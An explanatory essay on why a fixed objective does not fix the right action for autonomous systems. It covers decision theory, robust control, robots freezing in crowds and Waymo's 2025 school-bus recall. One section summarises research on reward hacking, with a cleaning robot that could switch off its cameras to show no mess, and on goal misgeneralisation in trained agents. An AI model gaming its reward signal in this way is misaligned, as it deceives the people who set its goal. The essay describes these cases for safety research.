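# When the goal is clear but the right action is not: fixed objectives in open, changing environments

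## Why a fixed goal does not fix the action

An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi or a software agent that runs errands online, chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal that people have set. People usually state the goal once, in words meant to apply everywhere, such as "carry the passenger there safely", but the system's surroundings are much less fixed. Sifakis (2026) points out in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a self-driving car has the same mission on a highway and in a city centre, while the specific goals it pursues can differ. The car controls its speed and steering, but the right speed depends on other vehicles, pedestrians and the weather, which it can't control.

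The *objective* is the rule that scores outcomes. An *environmental parameter* is any feature of the surroundings that can change which action scores best, such as rain, a pedestrian hidden behind a van, or a police officer's raised hand. A *policy* maps what a system observes to what it does. *Regret* is how much worse an action scores than the best one available in the same situation.

Let C(a, s) be the cost that the objective assigns to action a when the surroundings are in state s. The best action in state s is the one that minimizes C(a, s), and the regret of any other action is its cost minus that minimum. C never changes, but the system chooses only a, and a change in s can change which action is best. This argument is nearly trivial mathematically, but a designer would have to know a great deal in advance to keep up with changes in s.

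In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If the egg is good, the bowl is best, because it gives a six-egg omelet and no saucer to wash. If the egg is rotten, throwing it away is best, because breaking it into the bowl would ruin the other five. The cook's tastes are the same in both cases. The saucer is never the best choice once the state of the egg is known, since it always has to be washed. But a cook who doesn't know the state has to weigh the possible outcomes by how likely each is, and may sensibly use the saucer, even though another choice would turn out slightly better in either case.

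### A car at a junction

Suppose a driverless car has stopped at a junction. Its objective is to minimise the seconds of delay it causes, to its passenger or anyone else, plus 100,000 times the chance of a collision. One second of delay therefore counts the same as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. The car can go now, or it can wait 20 seconds, after which we assume for simplicity that the junction is empty and crossing carries no risk.

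On a quiet morning with a clear view, going now has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a collision. The penalty is 1 for going and 20 for waiting, so the car goes.

If a parked lorry blocks the view of the side road, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000. The penalty for going is then 50, so the car waits.

An ambulance comes up behind the car with its siren on and no room to pass. If the car waits, the ambulance has to back out and go round, losing three minutes. The car would cause that delay, so the extra 180 seconds raise the penalty for waiting to 200. The penalty for going is still 50, so the car goes.

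Then a police officer sees something that the lorry hides from the car, steps into the road and signals stop. The chance of a collision if the car goes is now 1 in 200, so the penalty for going is 500 and the car waits.

| Situation | Chance of collision if it goes | Cost of going | Cost of waiting | Best action | Regret of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 20 | Go | 19 |
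| View blocked | 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 20 | Wait | 30 |
| Ambulance behind as well | 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 200 | Go | 150 |
| Officer signals stop as well | 1 in 200 | 500 | 200 | Wait | 300 |

The best action changed three times, although the formula stayed the same. Going has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of a collision is below the penalty for waiting divided by 100,000. With nobody behind, that threshold is 1 in 5,000. The ambulance raises it to 1 in 500, so a greater risk is worth taking. The lorry and the officer change the risk itself.

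A rule such as "wait if you cannot see" works with the lorry alone but gives the wrong action once the ambulance arrives, so it cannot replace the arithmetic.

A car that keeps the formula can still choose the wrong action. Suppose its software detects the lorry and the ambulance but classifies the officer as an ordinary pedestrian. It compares 50 with 200 and drives off. The objective and the subtraction are both correct, but the action has a regret of 300, the largest in the table. Checking the formula would not reveal the error, because the error is in how the software classified the officer.

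### Counting the situations

The junction needed three yes-or-no parameters, which make eight combinations. If the officer's signal puts the chance at 1 in 200 whether or not the view is blocked, all eight reduce to a policy that anyone could write down and check: wait if the officer signals stop, or if something blocks the view and there is no ambulance, and otherwise go.

Twenty yes-or-no parameters have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Savage made a similar calculation for a dozen eggs, each rotten or not, which can be described in 4,096 ways. He also considered a cook who is unsure whether one bad egg spoils a six-egg omelet. He handled this doubt by splitting the egg's two states into four, two for each possible answer. This works, but each further doubt of this kind doubles the number of states again.

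A million combinations can be manageable. A simulator that tried one a second would finish in about twelve days, though with thirty parameters it would need 34 years. Often nobody has to try them all. Suppose each parameter adds its own fixed amount to the difference in cost between going and waiting, whatever the other parameters are. The designer can then measure twenty amounts and a starting value, add the starting value to the amounts that apply, and get the right action in all 1,048,576 cases, including those nobody has seen.

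This growth is a problem when parameters interact, meaning that the effect of one on the costs depends on the value of another. In the table above, the ambulance always adds 180 to the cost of waiting, so one measurement is enough. But suppose the siren also makes drivers on the side road brake. The hidden side road is then much less dangerous when an ambulance is present, and a designer who has measured the lorry and the ambulance separately will misjudge their combined effect. If only pairs of parameters interact, twenty parameters have 190 pair effects to measure, which is tedious but feasible. If any combination can have its own effect, the designer has to test all million combinations, because passing a test in one doesn't guarantee passing in another.

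### The conditions nobody listed

All of that counting assumed that somebody had a list of the twenty parameters. The computer scientist John McCarthy found that such a list is hard to complete. In 1960 he proposed a program that would hold its common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce what to do from them. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of using a rowboat to cross a river. The oars and rowlocks have to be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. However many such conditions the programmer writes down, somebody can think of another. McCarthy named this the *qualification problem*.

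McCarthy illustrates this with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver proposes walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle does not rule one out. Told that there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter. Shown the proper solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. Rewording the puzzle to exclude one possibility still leaves countless others. An *open environment* is one like this, whose relevant features nobody can list in advance. Later logicians solved a narrower version of the problem, in which some preconditions follow from constraints that the program already holds, but *Reasoning about Action* (2011) judges that those solutions leave McCarthy's original problem unsolved.

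McCarthy's own answer was a method for jumping to conclusions. The program contains the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. It then assumes that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If no fact implies that an oar is missing, the program concludes that the boat is usable. Adding the fact that the boat leaks makes the program withdraw that conclusion. Ordinary logic cannot do this, because extra premises never cancel a proof. The method describes fairly well how people reason about such problems, but McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. The earlier car, whose software has no category for an officer's signal, would apply the method properly and still conclude that nothing prevents it from going.

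McCarthy objects to handling unlikely possibilities, such as a sea monster, by assigning them tiny probabilities. He argues that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider such possibilities at all, and usually never set up the space of cases in which a monster would get a probability. A designer can reserve a little probability for "anything else", but that entry doesn't specify what happens, so it can't be used to judge whether going or waiting would be better if it came true.

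Savage reached a similar limit through probability. In his theory, a *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and a person chooses, all at once, a policy that gives a response to every state. Savage called this the "look before you leap" principle. Taken literally, it would require a person to decide now, in the smallest detail, how to act for the rest of their life under every possible turn of events. He called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought people could not follow the principle even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess. So he confined the theory in practice to *small worlds*, simplified models that ignore most distinctions. He said that he could not give general criteria for choosing a good small world, and that the choice may depend on judgement and experience.

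Savage recognized that the outcomes in a small world look certain but are not. When a man chooses between a sedan and a convertible, the convertible's value to him depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm. The 20 seconds of waiting at the junction also only look like a certain outcome. Savage also constructed a small world that satisfies every axiom of his theory but yields probabilities that disagree with those of the larger world around it. A model's internal consistency is therefore no evidence that it includes everything important.

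Many of his successors dropped the restriction. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that modern followers treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. He compares them to people who do flat geometry on a round earth, which works only for small triangles. He still rates the theory as good a modelling tool as any on offer. In engineering, small and large worlds can be fairly easy to tell apart at the extremes. A manufacturer looking for the can that uses the least tin is in a small world and can establish that no other design does better. The designer of an aircraft's flight control system is in a large world, according to *Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds*, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain for a provably best answer. A car in a city is surely closer to the aircraft.

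### Wrong goal, wrongly learned goal, unclear action

When an autonomous system does harm, a bystander sees only the harm. At least three different faults can cause it, and they need different repairs.

The designer may have written the goal down wrongly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess, which it could do by switching off its cameras. The written goal was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wanted, and more data or better learning would only make the robot better at exploiting the difference between the two.

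Even when the designer's scoring rule is right, training may produce a system that pursues something else. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard example. An agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, collecting the coin and reaching that spot had required the same actions. Moving the coin created a difference between training and use, known as *distribution shift*, and the two goals then required different actions.

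*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, avoiding every obstacle while accumulating penalties, even though its observations included its score. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They do not count this second result as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had lost its competence. In another test, agents earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents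 trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to encounter a world without monsters, did not do this.

Recent work tries to predict or prevent goal misgeneralization. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether training history predicts their behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains for the policy whose largest regret across situations is as small as possible.

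In the remaining case, which is the subject from here on, the system pursues the right goal, but the right action is unclear because the system lacks a fact or cannot tell what a fact implies. The car at the junction that misses the officer is an example. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described a system that has the correct objective and would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, but whose data are poor or whose model is too crude. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls such failures "mistakes" and names the complexity of the real world as their main cause. In one of its examples, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In another, an assistant makes a joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

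The phrase about perfect beliefs suggests a practical test, which is to give the agent the missing fact and see what changes. If the junction car is told that the officer's signal means a 1 in 200 chance of a crash, the same formula makes it wait. The sphere-visiting agent already had the relevant fact available and carried on. Better information about the office would help the cleaning robot hide the mess.

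A system can make the same error every time even when its goal is right, so counting errors over repeated trials is a limited test of whether the goal is wrong. For example, a self-driving car that cannot recognise traffic officers will drive past every one of them, however good its goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias, which recurs, and variance, which changes from run to run. They read bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and found that variance made up more of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. This is useful evidence against attributing every failure to a hidden purpose, but their method would also classify the car's errors as bias.

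There is some disagreement about how much an unclear action matters. Shah and colleagues (2025) set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already deals well with human mistakes and should do about as well with those of machines. Their concern, though, is harm on the scale of humanity, which is far greater than the harm from a taxi in the wrong lane. The remedies they list in passing are more capable systems, keeping AI away from extreme stakes, automatic checks on each action, and release in stages. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the problem more weight. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving goals reliably requires what they call requisite variety, which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. On that definition, people can lose control of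 an outcome through a machine even when nobody disputes its goal.

An unclear action is also harder to distinguish from a badly written goal than the test suggests. If the junction formula had counted only the passenger's seconds, the car would have stayed in front of the ambulance even with all the facts, and a bystander could not have distinguished it from a car that had not detected the siren. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that no objective written by a human ever quite captures what people want. If he is right, a perfectly correct goal is an idealisation, and in real cases of unclear action the goal will usually be slightly wrong too.

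## A robot in a crowd: why cautious planning can freeze

A system can have a correct goal, written as an exact formula, and a policy mathematically derived to minimise that formula, and still fail because one number in the designer's model of the world is off by little more than one per cent. The control theorist John Doyle proved this with a small example in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978), which shows that these controllers have no guaranteed margin for such errors.

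An LQG regulator controls a system with linear behaviour, a quadratic cost and Gaussian disturbances, which are random with a bell-curve distribution. A filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a feedback rule turns the estimate into a command. The *margin* is how far the real system can differ from the model before errors grow instead of dying away. A controller that measures the whole state exactly needs no filter and has a comfortable guaranteed margin. Doyle asked whether any margin is still guaranteed with the filter added.

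His example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and a command u:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

The prime marks a rate of change, w is a random disturbance of strength σ, and the sensor measures only x₁, with some noise. Without control, the system is unstable. The optimal controller minimizes the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how heavily errors count relative to control effort. The optimal feedback gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). When q and σ are both 60, both gains are 10.

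Suppose the actuator, the motor that carries out the command, delivers m times the commanded output, while the filter is still designed for m = 1. Doyle derived two necessary conditions for stability. The first, 1 + (1 − m)df > 0, here requires m to be below 1.01. The second, d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0, requires m to be above 0.92. These conditions are not sufficient, and the full stability test for these numbers raises the lower limit to about 0.93. A motor slightly more than 1% stronger than specified therefore makes the system unstable under the optimal controller. If the controller could measure both variables exactly, the same feedback gain would keep the system stable at any m above 0.2.

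The margin shrinks as the designer demands more. It allows m to rise above 1 by only 1/(df), so gains of 100 would leave a margin of one part in ten thousand. Doyle remarks that engineers had often increased these same settings in the hope of making their controllers less sensitive. Many optimal controllers are robust, but optimality under one model doesn't guarantee anything about performance under a slightly different one, and Doyle told designers to test the margins of each design.

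### Planning for the worst case

The standard answer is to stop designing for a single model. The designer writes down an *uncertainty set* U, which holds every state of the surroundings that the design has to cope with. Worst-case planning then picks the action whose worst result over that set is least bad:

choose a to minimise the maximum, over all s in U, of C(a, s).

Engineers who score outcomes by reward instead of cost write the same rule as a max-min, choosing the action whose minimum reward over the states is largest. For Doyle's system, U might contain every actuator gain m from 0.8 to 1.2. The designer would accept a somewhat higher cost at m = 1 to get a controller that stays stable across the whole range.

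Suppose the car at the junction can't tell whether the chance of a collision is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 2,000. Going has an expected loss of 1 at the lower risk and 50 at the higher one, while waiting has a loss of 20 either way, so worst-case planning makes the car wait. When the risk is the lower one, as on a quiet morning, waiting has a regret of 19. If the risk is the higher one in fewer than about 39% of such crossings, a car that always went would do better on average.

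How cautious worst-case planning is depends on which possibilities the designer includes in the set. It does not always lead to standing still. With the ambulance behind it, the same car would go, because waiting would then be worse than even the worst case of going.

Most robots make a chain of decisions, in which each one changes the situation for the next. The usual model for this is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a cost c(s, a) for each action in each state, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′. The planner works out the value of each state, meaning the lowest expected cost from there on, by solving

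V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single table of probabilities with a set of tables that the designer considers possible, and takes the worst of them inside the brackets before minimising over actions. The calculation stays manageable if the worst table can be chosen separately for each state and action, but this makes the plan too pessimistic. If a steady wind could be blowing from either the left or the right, a delivery drone's planner will allow for a wind that switches sides at the worst moments. Worst-case assumptions also compound over many steps. If a robot crosses ten wet tiles and its chance of slipping on each is between 1% and 5%, the chance of at least one slip is between about 10% and 40%, and the robust planner uses 40%.

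Another family of methods calculates which states still allow the robot to avoid a collision. Because of its speed or heading, a robot can be some way from an obstacle and already be unable to avoid it. The exact calculation is too slow to repeat each time the surroundings change, so Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks to approximate it. Ground and flying robots avoided collisions better with this method than with distance checks, especially when the obstacles moved. The boundary between safe and unsafe states is valid only under the assumed models, including a model of how the obstacles move.

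That assumption fits pedestrians poorly. Someone who walks at 1.3 metres per second can be anywhere within 6.5 metres of where they started after five seconds, an area of about 130 square metres. If U contains every place a person could reach, one pedestrian is enough to block a fairly large room.

### How a planner runs out of paths

Real crowd planners use probabilities and are less strict than that, but they still get stuck. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

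Suppose a planner predicts that each pedestrian has a 10% chance of blocking a path, independently of the others. With n pedestrians, the path is clear with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for 5 people, 12% for 20 and 0.5% for 50. A planner that rejects any path with more than a 30% chance of a collision would accept a path with three such people and reject one with four. Having many paths to choose from doesn't help if each one has similar odds.

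The forecasts also get worse further into the future. A common method assumes that a person will keep moving at their current velocity, with some random acceleration. Without new measurements, the region where the person might be keeps growing. A few seconds ahead, the regions for different people overlap and cover the floor.

Better forecasting therefore looks like the solution, and it helps a lot in the arithmetic above. If the chance that each person blocks the path falls from 10% to 1%, a path past 50 people is clear 61% of the time. Several groups of roboticists took this approach. Some built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others fixed the forecast's uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would replan as it got closer anyway.

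Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect forecasts of this kind cannot solve the problem. If the planner knew every pedestrian's true future path, it would score each route by its length plus penalties for colliding with anyone on those paths. The floor has a fixed area and each extra person takes up more of it, so the best available score can only get worse as the crowd grows. Uncertainty spreads each person over still more floor, so an imperfect forecast can only worsen the score further.

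Cautious planning can fail even when only a few people are nearby. If a few friends walk side by side down a corridor towards the robot, the forecast shows them blocking the way, so the planner sends the robot back or tries to squeeze it along the side. A person in the robot's place would keep walking, and the friends would let them through.

In this argument, a "perfect" forecast gives the paths people would take if nothing the robot did affected them. The earlier formula, C(a, s), also assumed that the surroundings determined s regardless of which a the system chose. In a crowd, the state depends partly on the action, so the cost is C(a, s(a)). Trautman's proof would not apply to a forecast that covered people's reactions to each of the robot's options, and his remedy is roughly that kind of forecast.

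### Modelling people who make room

To put reactions into the forecast, Trautman treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everybody's movements jointly, with nobody having priority. He rejects the other obvious approach, assuming that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot picks, because it amounts to assuming that the robot controls the crowd and would produce a robot that is obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

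The model is called *interacting Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case over the smooth paths that somebody might walk. Each person gets one, fitted to recorded tracks and updated as the cameras follow them, and the robot gets one too. Up to this point everyone moves independently. The model then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for each pair of walkers at each moment:

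1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h is roughly how close pedestrians come when they pass each other, and α is a number just below 1. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same spot, 0.40 at distance h and 0.87 at twice that distance. This makes combinations in which two people collide very unlikely, while those in which both swerve a little keep most of their probability.

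A robot has more room to plan when its forecast allows for pedestrians moving aside too. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach each other head-on and need 80 centimetres between them, and the penalty for each one's sidestep grows with the square of its length. If the forecast assumes the pedestrian will keep to a fixed path, the robot has to move the whole 80 centimetres. If both can move and are equally flexible, the most probable outcome is that each moves 40 centimetres, which halves the total penalty. With a row of people, allowing for their movement can give the robot a gap where it would otherwise have none.

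The computer plans by drawing many random combinations of paths, weighting each by its pairwise factors, and looking for the most probable one. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, the cameras record where everyone has moved, and the computer repeats the calculation about ten times a second. Planning and forecasting become the same operation, because the robot does what the model predicts a cooperative walker would do in its place.

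The method requires a lot of computation. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) estimates that good coverage takes on the order of 2^(2nT) samples for n people and T steps of lookahead. With five people and ten steps, that is 2^100. Planners that forecast the robot and the people separately avoid this computation, but he finds that they tend to be too cautious or too aggressive.

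Before building anything, Trautman tested the model on video of a crowded university doorway in Zurich. In ten crossings, he gave the planner the same start and destination as a real pedestrian. Its paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner with no cooperation model. This is fairly weak evidence, because the crowd in the video had already parted for a human. The test could only show that the planner predicted the gap.

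### The cafeteria study

Trautman tested a robot in the Chandler dining hall at Caltech during lunch. It had to cross six metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Diners in a crowd hardly noticed the first version, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

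*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reported 488 runs over about three months. An operator walked a few metres behind the robot and stopped it whenever it came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Any run stopped this way counted as unsafe.

| Planner | What it assumes about people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
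| Noncooperative | They head for likely destinations and ignore the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | They avoid the robot and each other; one destination each | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal version | The same, with several possible destinations each | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive | A forecast half a second ahead; the robot only goes straight or stops | 80 | None |
| Human driver | The driver's own judgement | 85 | None |

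Without a cooperation model, the robot was unsafe more than three times as often as with the best one. The simpler cooperative planner had a cruder forecast of where each diner was going than the noncooperative planner did, but it was unsafe less than half as often. Accounting for people's reactions seems to have improved safety more than knowing their destinations did.

The noncooperative robot seldom stopped completely. It planned as if people would not react to it, found no path through the middle of the crowd, and crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting things. A planner that assumes people won't make room can therefore be more dangerous than one that expects them to.

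The reactive planner did freeze. Ten times a second it picked the fastest forward speed that kept the chance of a collision under a limit, and if no speed qualified it stood still. It was always safe, but it could not get through a crowd with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. If a run began in a denser crowd, the robot waited until enough people had left. Its objective included reaching the other side, so by that measure it failed too. Trautman and colleagues add that diners found a motionless robot hard to interpret, since it might have been switched off or waiting for them. The cooperative robot kept turning and searching for a way through even when it couldn't advance, and people responded to this movement. One diner worked out what it was doing and kept stepping in front of it.

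The threefold difference somewhat overstates the benefit, because the planners did not face the same crowds. The noncooperative planner made a larger share of its runs at high density, where every planner does badly. If the multi-goal planner had kept its own failure rate at each density but faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs instead of 19%. If the noncooperative planner had instead faced the multi-goal planner's lighter crowds, its rate would have fallen to about 48%. With either adjustment, the noncooperative planner still fails roughly two to two and a half times as often. Trautman, who had designed the cooperative planners, also made all the emergency stops himself.

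Cooperation did not prevent failure in the two densest groups of runs, where the multi-goal planner failed in all five attempts and the noncooperative planner in 15 of 16. The 2013 paper's claim that the multi-goal planner performs about as well as human drivers near one person per square metre is hard to take at face value, because it is based on crossing times, which only completed runs have. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), lowers the density to about 0.8 people per square metre.

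### Learned planners in denser crowds

Trautman chose the formula for mutual avoidance by hand. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) argues that hand-made formulas based on distance capture only simple interactions and fail in complex crowds. Its model learns the joint behaviour from data. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) trains the robot's policy directly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It also gives the robot a way to recover when the crowd hides the landmarks it uses to locate itself.

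Learned policies are subject to distribution shift, since the crowd in use may be denser than any crowd in training. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, measured this in simulation. They trained policies among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a three-metre square and tested them with up to 21, without further training. With 21 pedestrians, their own policy reached its destination without a collision in 86% of episodes. Two older learned methods succeeded in only 12% and 10%, but both were below 50% even with 11 pedestrians, the fewest used in training. For ORCA, a geometric method that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions, the figure was 75%. It froze more often as the crowd grew, even though it had the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian.

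The policy receives a fixed row of input slots, one per nearby pedestrian, sorted by distance. Zhang and colleagues cap how many slots can be filled, so the rest always hold the same placeholder value. Without the cap, the policy did equally well with up to 15 pedestrians, at about 95%, but fell to 25% with 17 and to 2% with 21. In these larger crowds, slots that had held a constant throughout training contained data about real pedestrians. The policy had never learned to handle that data, and no test inside the training range would have revealed the fault.

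A training penalty for coming close to people adds up over everyone nearby, so in a thick crowd it can outweigh the reward for reaching the destination. Zhang and colleagues shrink the penalty per person as the crowd gets denser. With 21 pedestrians, the version with the scaled penalty scored 86%, while the version with an unscaled penalty scored 80%, hardly better than having no such penalty. The reward that stands in for the robot's goal during training therefore has to change with crowd density, even though the goal stays the same.

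All the pedestrians in these tests follow a rule programmed into the simulator. Real pedestrians are a harder test, and the case for cooperation models has recently become weaker there.

### When people do not yield

A planner that counts on others to make room puts them at risk as well as itself. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that this risk is real. In the study, 80 people, two at a time, built towers of coloured blocks at tables around the edge of a space 3.5 metres square while a robot moved between the same tables. The robot used a different forecasting method in each of five trials. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep their current velocity. The other two included cooperation. One was a neural network trained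 on recorded pedestrians, and the other was CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and the robot contribute equally to avoiding each other.

The cooperative forecasts gave no clear gain. Teams completed more with the robot that ignored people than with either cooperative one. People also walked less direct routes around CoHAN than around any of the other four. But people reported less discomfort with the neural network than with the robot that ignored them, and one participant wrote that the neural network robot seemed to be operated by a human by remote control.

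To find out why, Stratton and colleagues scored how much each party's movements helped to prevent an approaching collision, with positive scores for moving out of the way and negative scores for moving further into it. The robot averaged +0.03 and the people −0.04 at the University of Michigan, compared with +0.18 and +0.02 at the laboratory in Toulouse. People did less than the robot to avoid collisions in both places, and in Michigan their movements made matters slightly worse on average. The robots' weights, about 25 kilograms in Michigan and 227 in Toulouse, may have contributed to the difference between the sites, although the two groups of people differed in other ways too. In Michigan people often ignored the robot and reached around it to place their blocks. CoHAN's forecasts were off by an average of 1.5 metres there, compared with 0.95 metres in Toulouse.

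This result doesn't refute the cafeteria study, because the settings are very different. The diners were strangers crossing an open floor with room to step aside. The tower builders had a job to finish at a particular table, and the robot was in front of it. People's willingness to make room is itself a parameter of the environment, and a planner can easily get it wrong.

In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue that robots freeze mainly because they misjudge how willing people are to share space. They note that performance in crowds drops about threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, which is below the density at which robots stop completely. They therefore treat overcautious and overaggressive movement at any density as forms of the same failure. One example is a driverless car that creeps across an intersection.

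Sun and colleagues give the example of a robot and a pedestrian who approach a doorway from opposite sides. The door is just wide enough for both. A robot that forecasts first and plans afterwards predicts that the pedestrian will take the middle, so it makes a needless detour. A robot that plans jointly, but assumes that the pedestrian is as flexible at the door as in open space, predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then dash through the gap, and plans a similar dash for itself. The two pass through together only when the model lets both parties' flexibility change as they near the door. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is one simulated encounter, and they leave open how to do the calculation fast enough for a real crowd.

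Driverless cars have the same problem when they merge. Suppose traffic moves at 15 metres per second with gaps of 30 metres, and the car needs 45. If the planner forecasts that everyone will hold their speed, no gap will ever be long enough, and the car will wait until traffic thins. An interactive planner forecasts how other drivers would respond to each action the car could take. If the car signals and edges over, the driver behind might slow to 12 metres per second, which would add the missing 15 metres in five seconds. But if that driver doesn't slow down, the car will have moved towards a gap that is still too short.

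Trautman replies that observation overrides the assumption. The model begins by expecting a person to give way, but if the person keeps going straight as the robot approaches, the model changes its forecast and the robot goes round. He reports that this happened in the cafeteria. How well this works depends heavily on speed, however. In the second it might take to notice that somebody isn't yielding, the cafeteria robot travels at most 30 centimetres, while a car in that traffic travels 15 metres.

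A more dependable approach is to count on people's cooperation when choosing a route, but to check the next moment against the worst case. The cafeteria robot did roughly this. Its plans relied on diners to make room, but it cut its forward speed to zero whenever a collision was imminent. It could stop from full speed in about half a second, within 15 centimetres, so the worst-case check only had to cover a very short time. Nobody can move far in that time, so the check seldom ruled out every move. A car braking hard from 15 metres per second needs about 14 metres to stop, so its check has to look much further ahead and will rule out more of the road. The approach also assumes that stopping is safe, which is a much better assumption in a dining hall than in a lane of traffic.

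## Driverless taxis and stopped school buses: when two parts of a goal conflict

A stopped car can't hit anyone, but it can block other vehicles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, designed its cars to stop for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, and also to avoid holding up buses and other vehicles with priority. In autumn 2025, some of its cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove past it while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

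### The recall

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed on 10 December 2025 with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A *recall* is a manufacturer's notice to NHTSA of a safety defect. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update.

While a car was yielding to a school bus, its software sometimes calculated that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way. The cars already had a feature to avoid impeding priority vehicles, but this behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo put into wide use in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, and the new predictions began to trigger the feature during stops for school buses.

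In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, it decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

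When a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out, the updated software puts staying stopped ahead of getting out of the way. Waymo describes the correction as a change in which requirement takes priority, not in how the software makes its predictions.

### How a new forecast changes the action

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the objective sets the penalty for staying at 30 times the chance that the car is impeding a priority vehicle, and the penalty for going, which means passing a stopped school bus, at a fixed 20. If the software forecasts a chance of 0.1, the penalty for staying is 3, so the car stays. If a new release forecasts 0.9 in the same scene, the penalty for staying is 27, so the car goes. The action changes once the forecast passes two-thirds, even though the goal and the weights are the same.

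The new forecasts could even be more accurate on average than the old ones. Engineers who tested only the forecasts might see an improvement and approve the release, because the fault appears only when the forecasts are used in the sum.

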